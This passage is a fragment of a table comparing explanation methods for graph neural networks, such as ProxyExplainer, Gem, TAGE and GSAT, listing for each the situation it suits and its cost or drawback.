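| The same, and mixed graphs look unrealistic | ProxyExplainer | A generator to train, which may restore removed evidence |
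| The same, with a reliable substitute GNN available | A separate evaluator, as in RAW-Explainer | A second GNN to train; masks may describe it instead of the original |
| Masks mix fragments of several motifs | K-FactExplainer with three scorers | About 15% more time per molecule |
| Soft masks give a poor training signal | Gem | One GNN run per edge; redundant evidence goes unnoticed |
| One GNN serves many tasks | TAGE | A separate check for each task |
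| The model itself is still open to change | GSAT | A different model, which needs its own validation |
| Explanations must cover time as well as edges | The 2026 dynamic-graph explainer | Training, with no clear gain in faithfulness over gradients |
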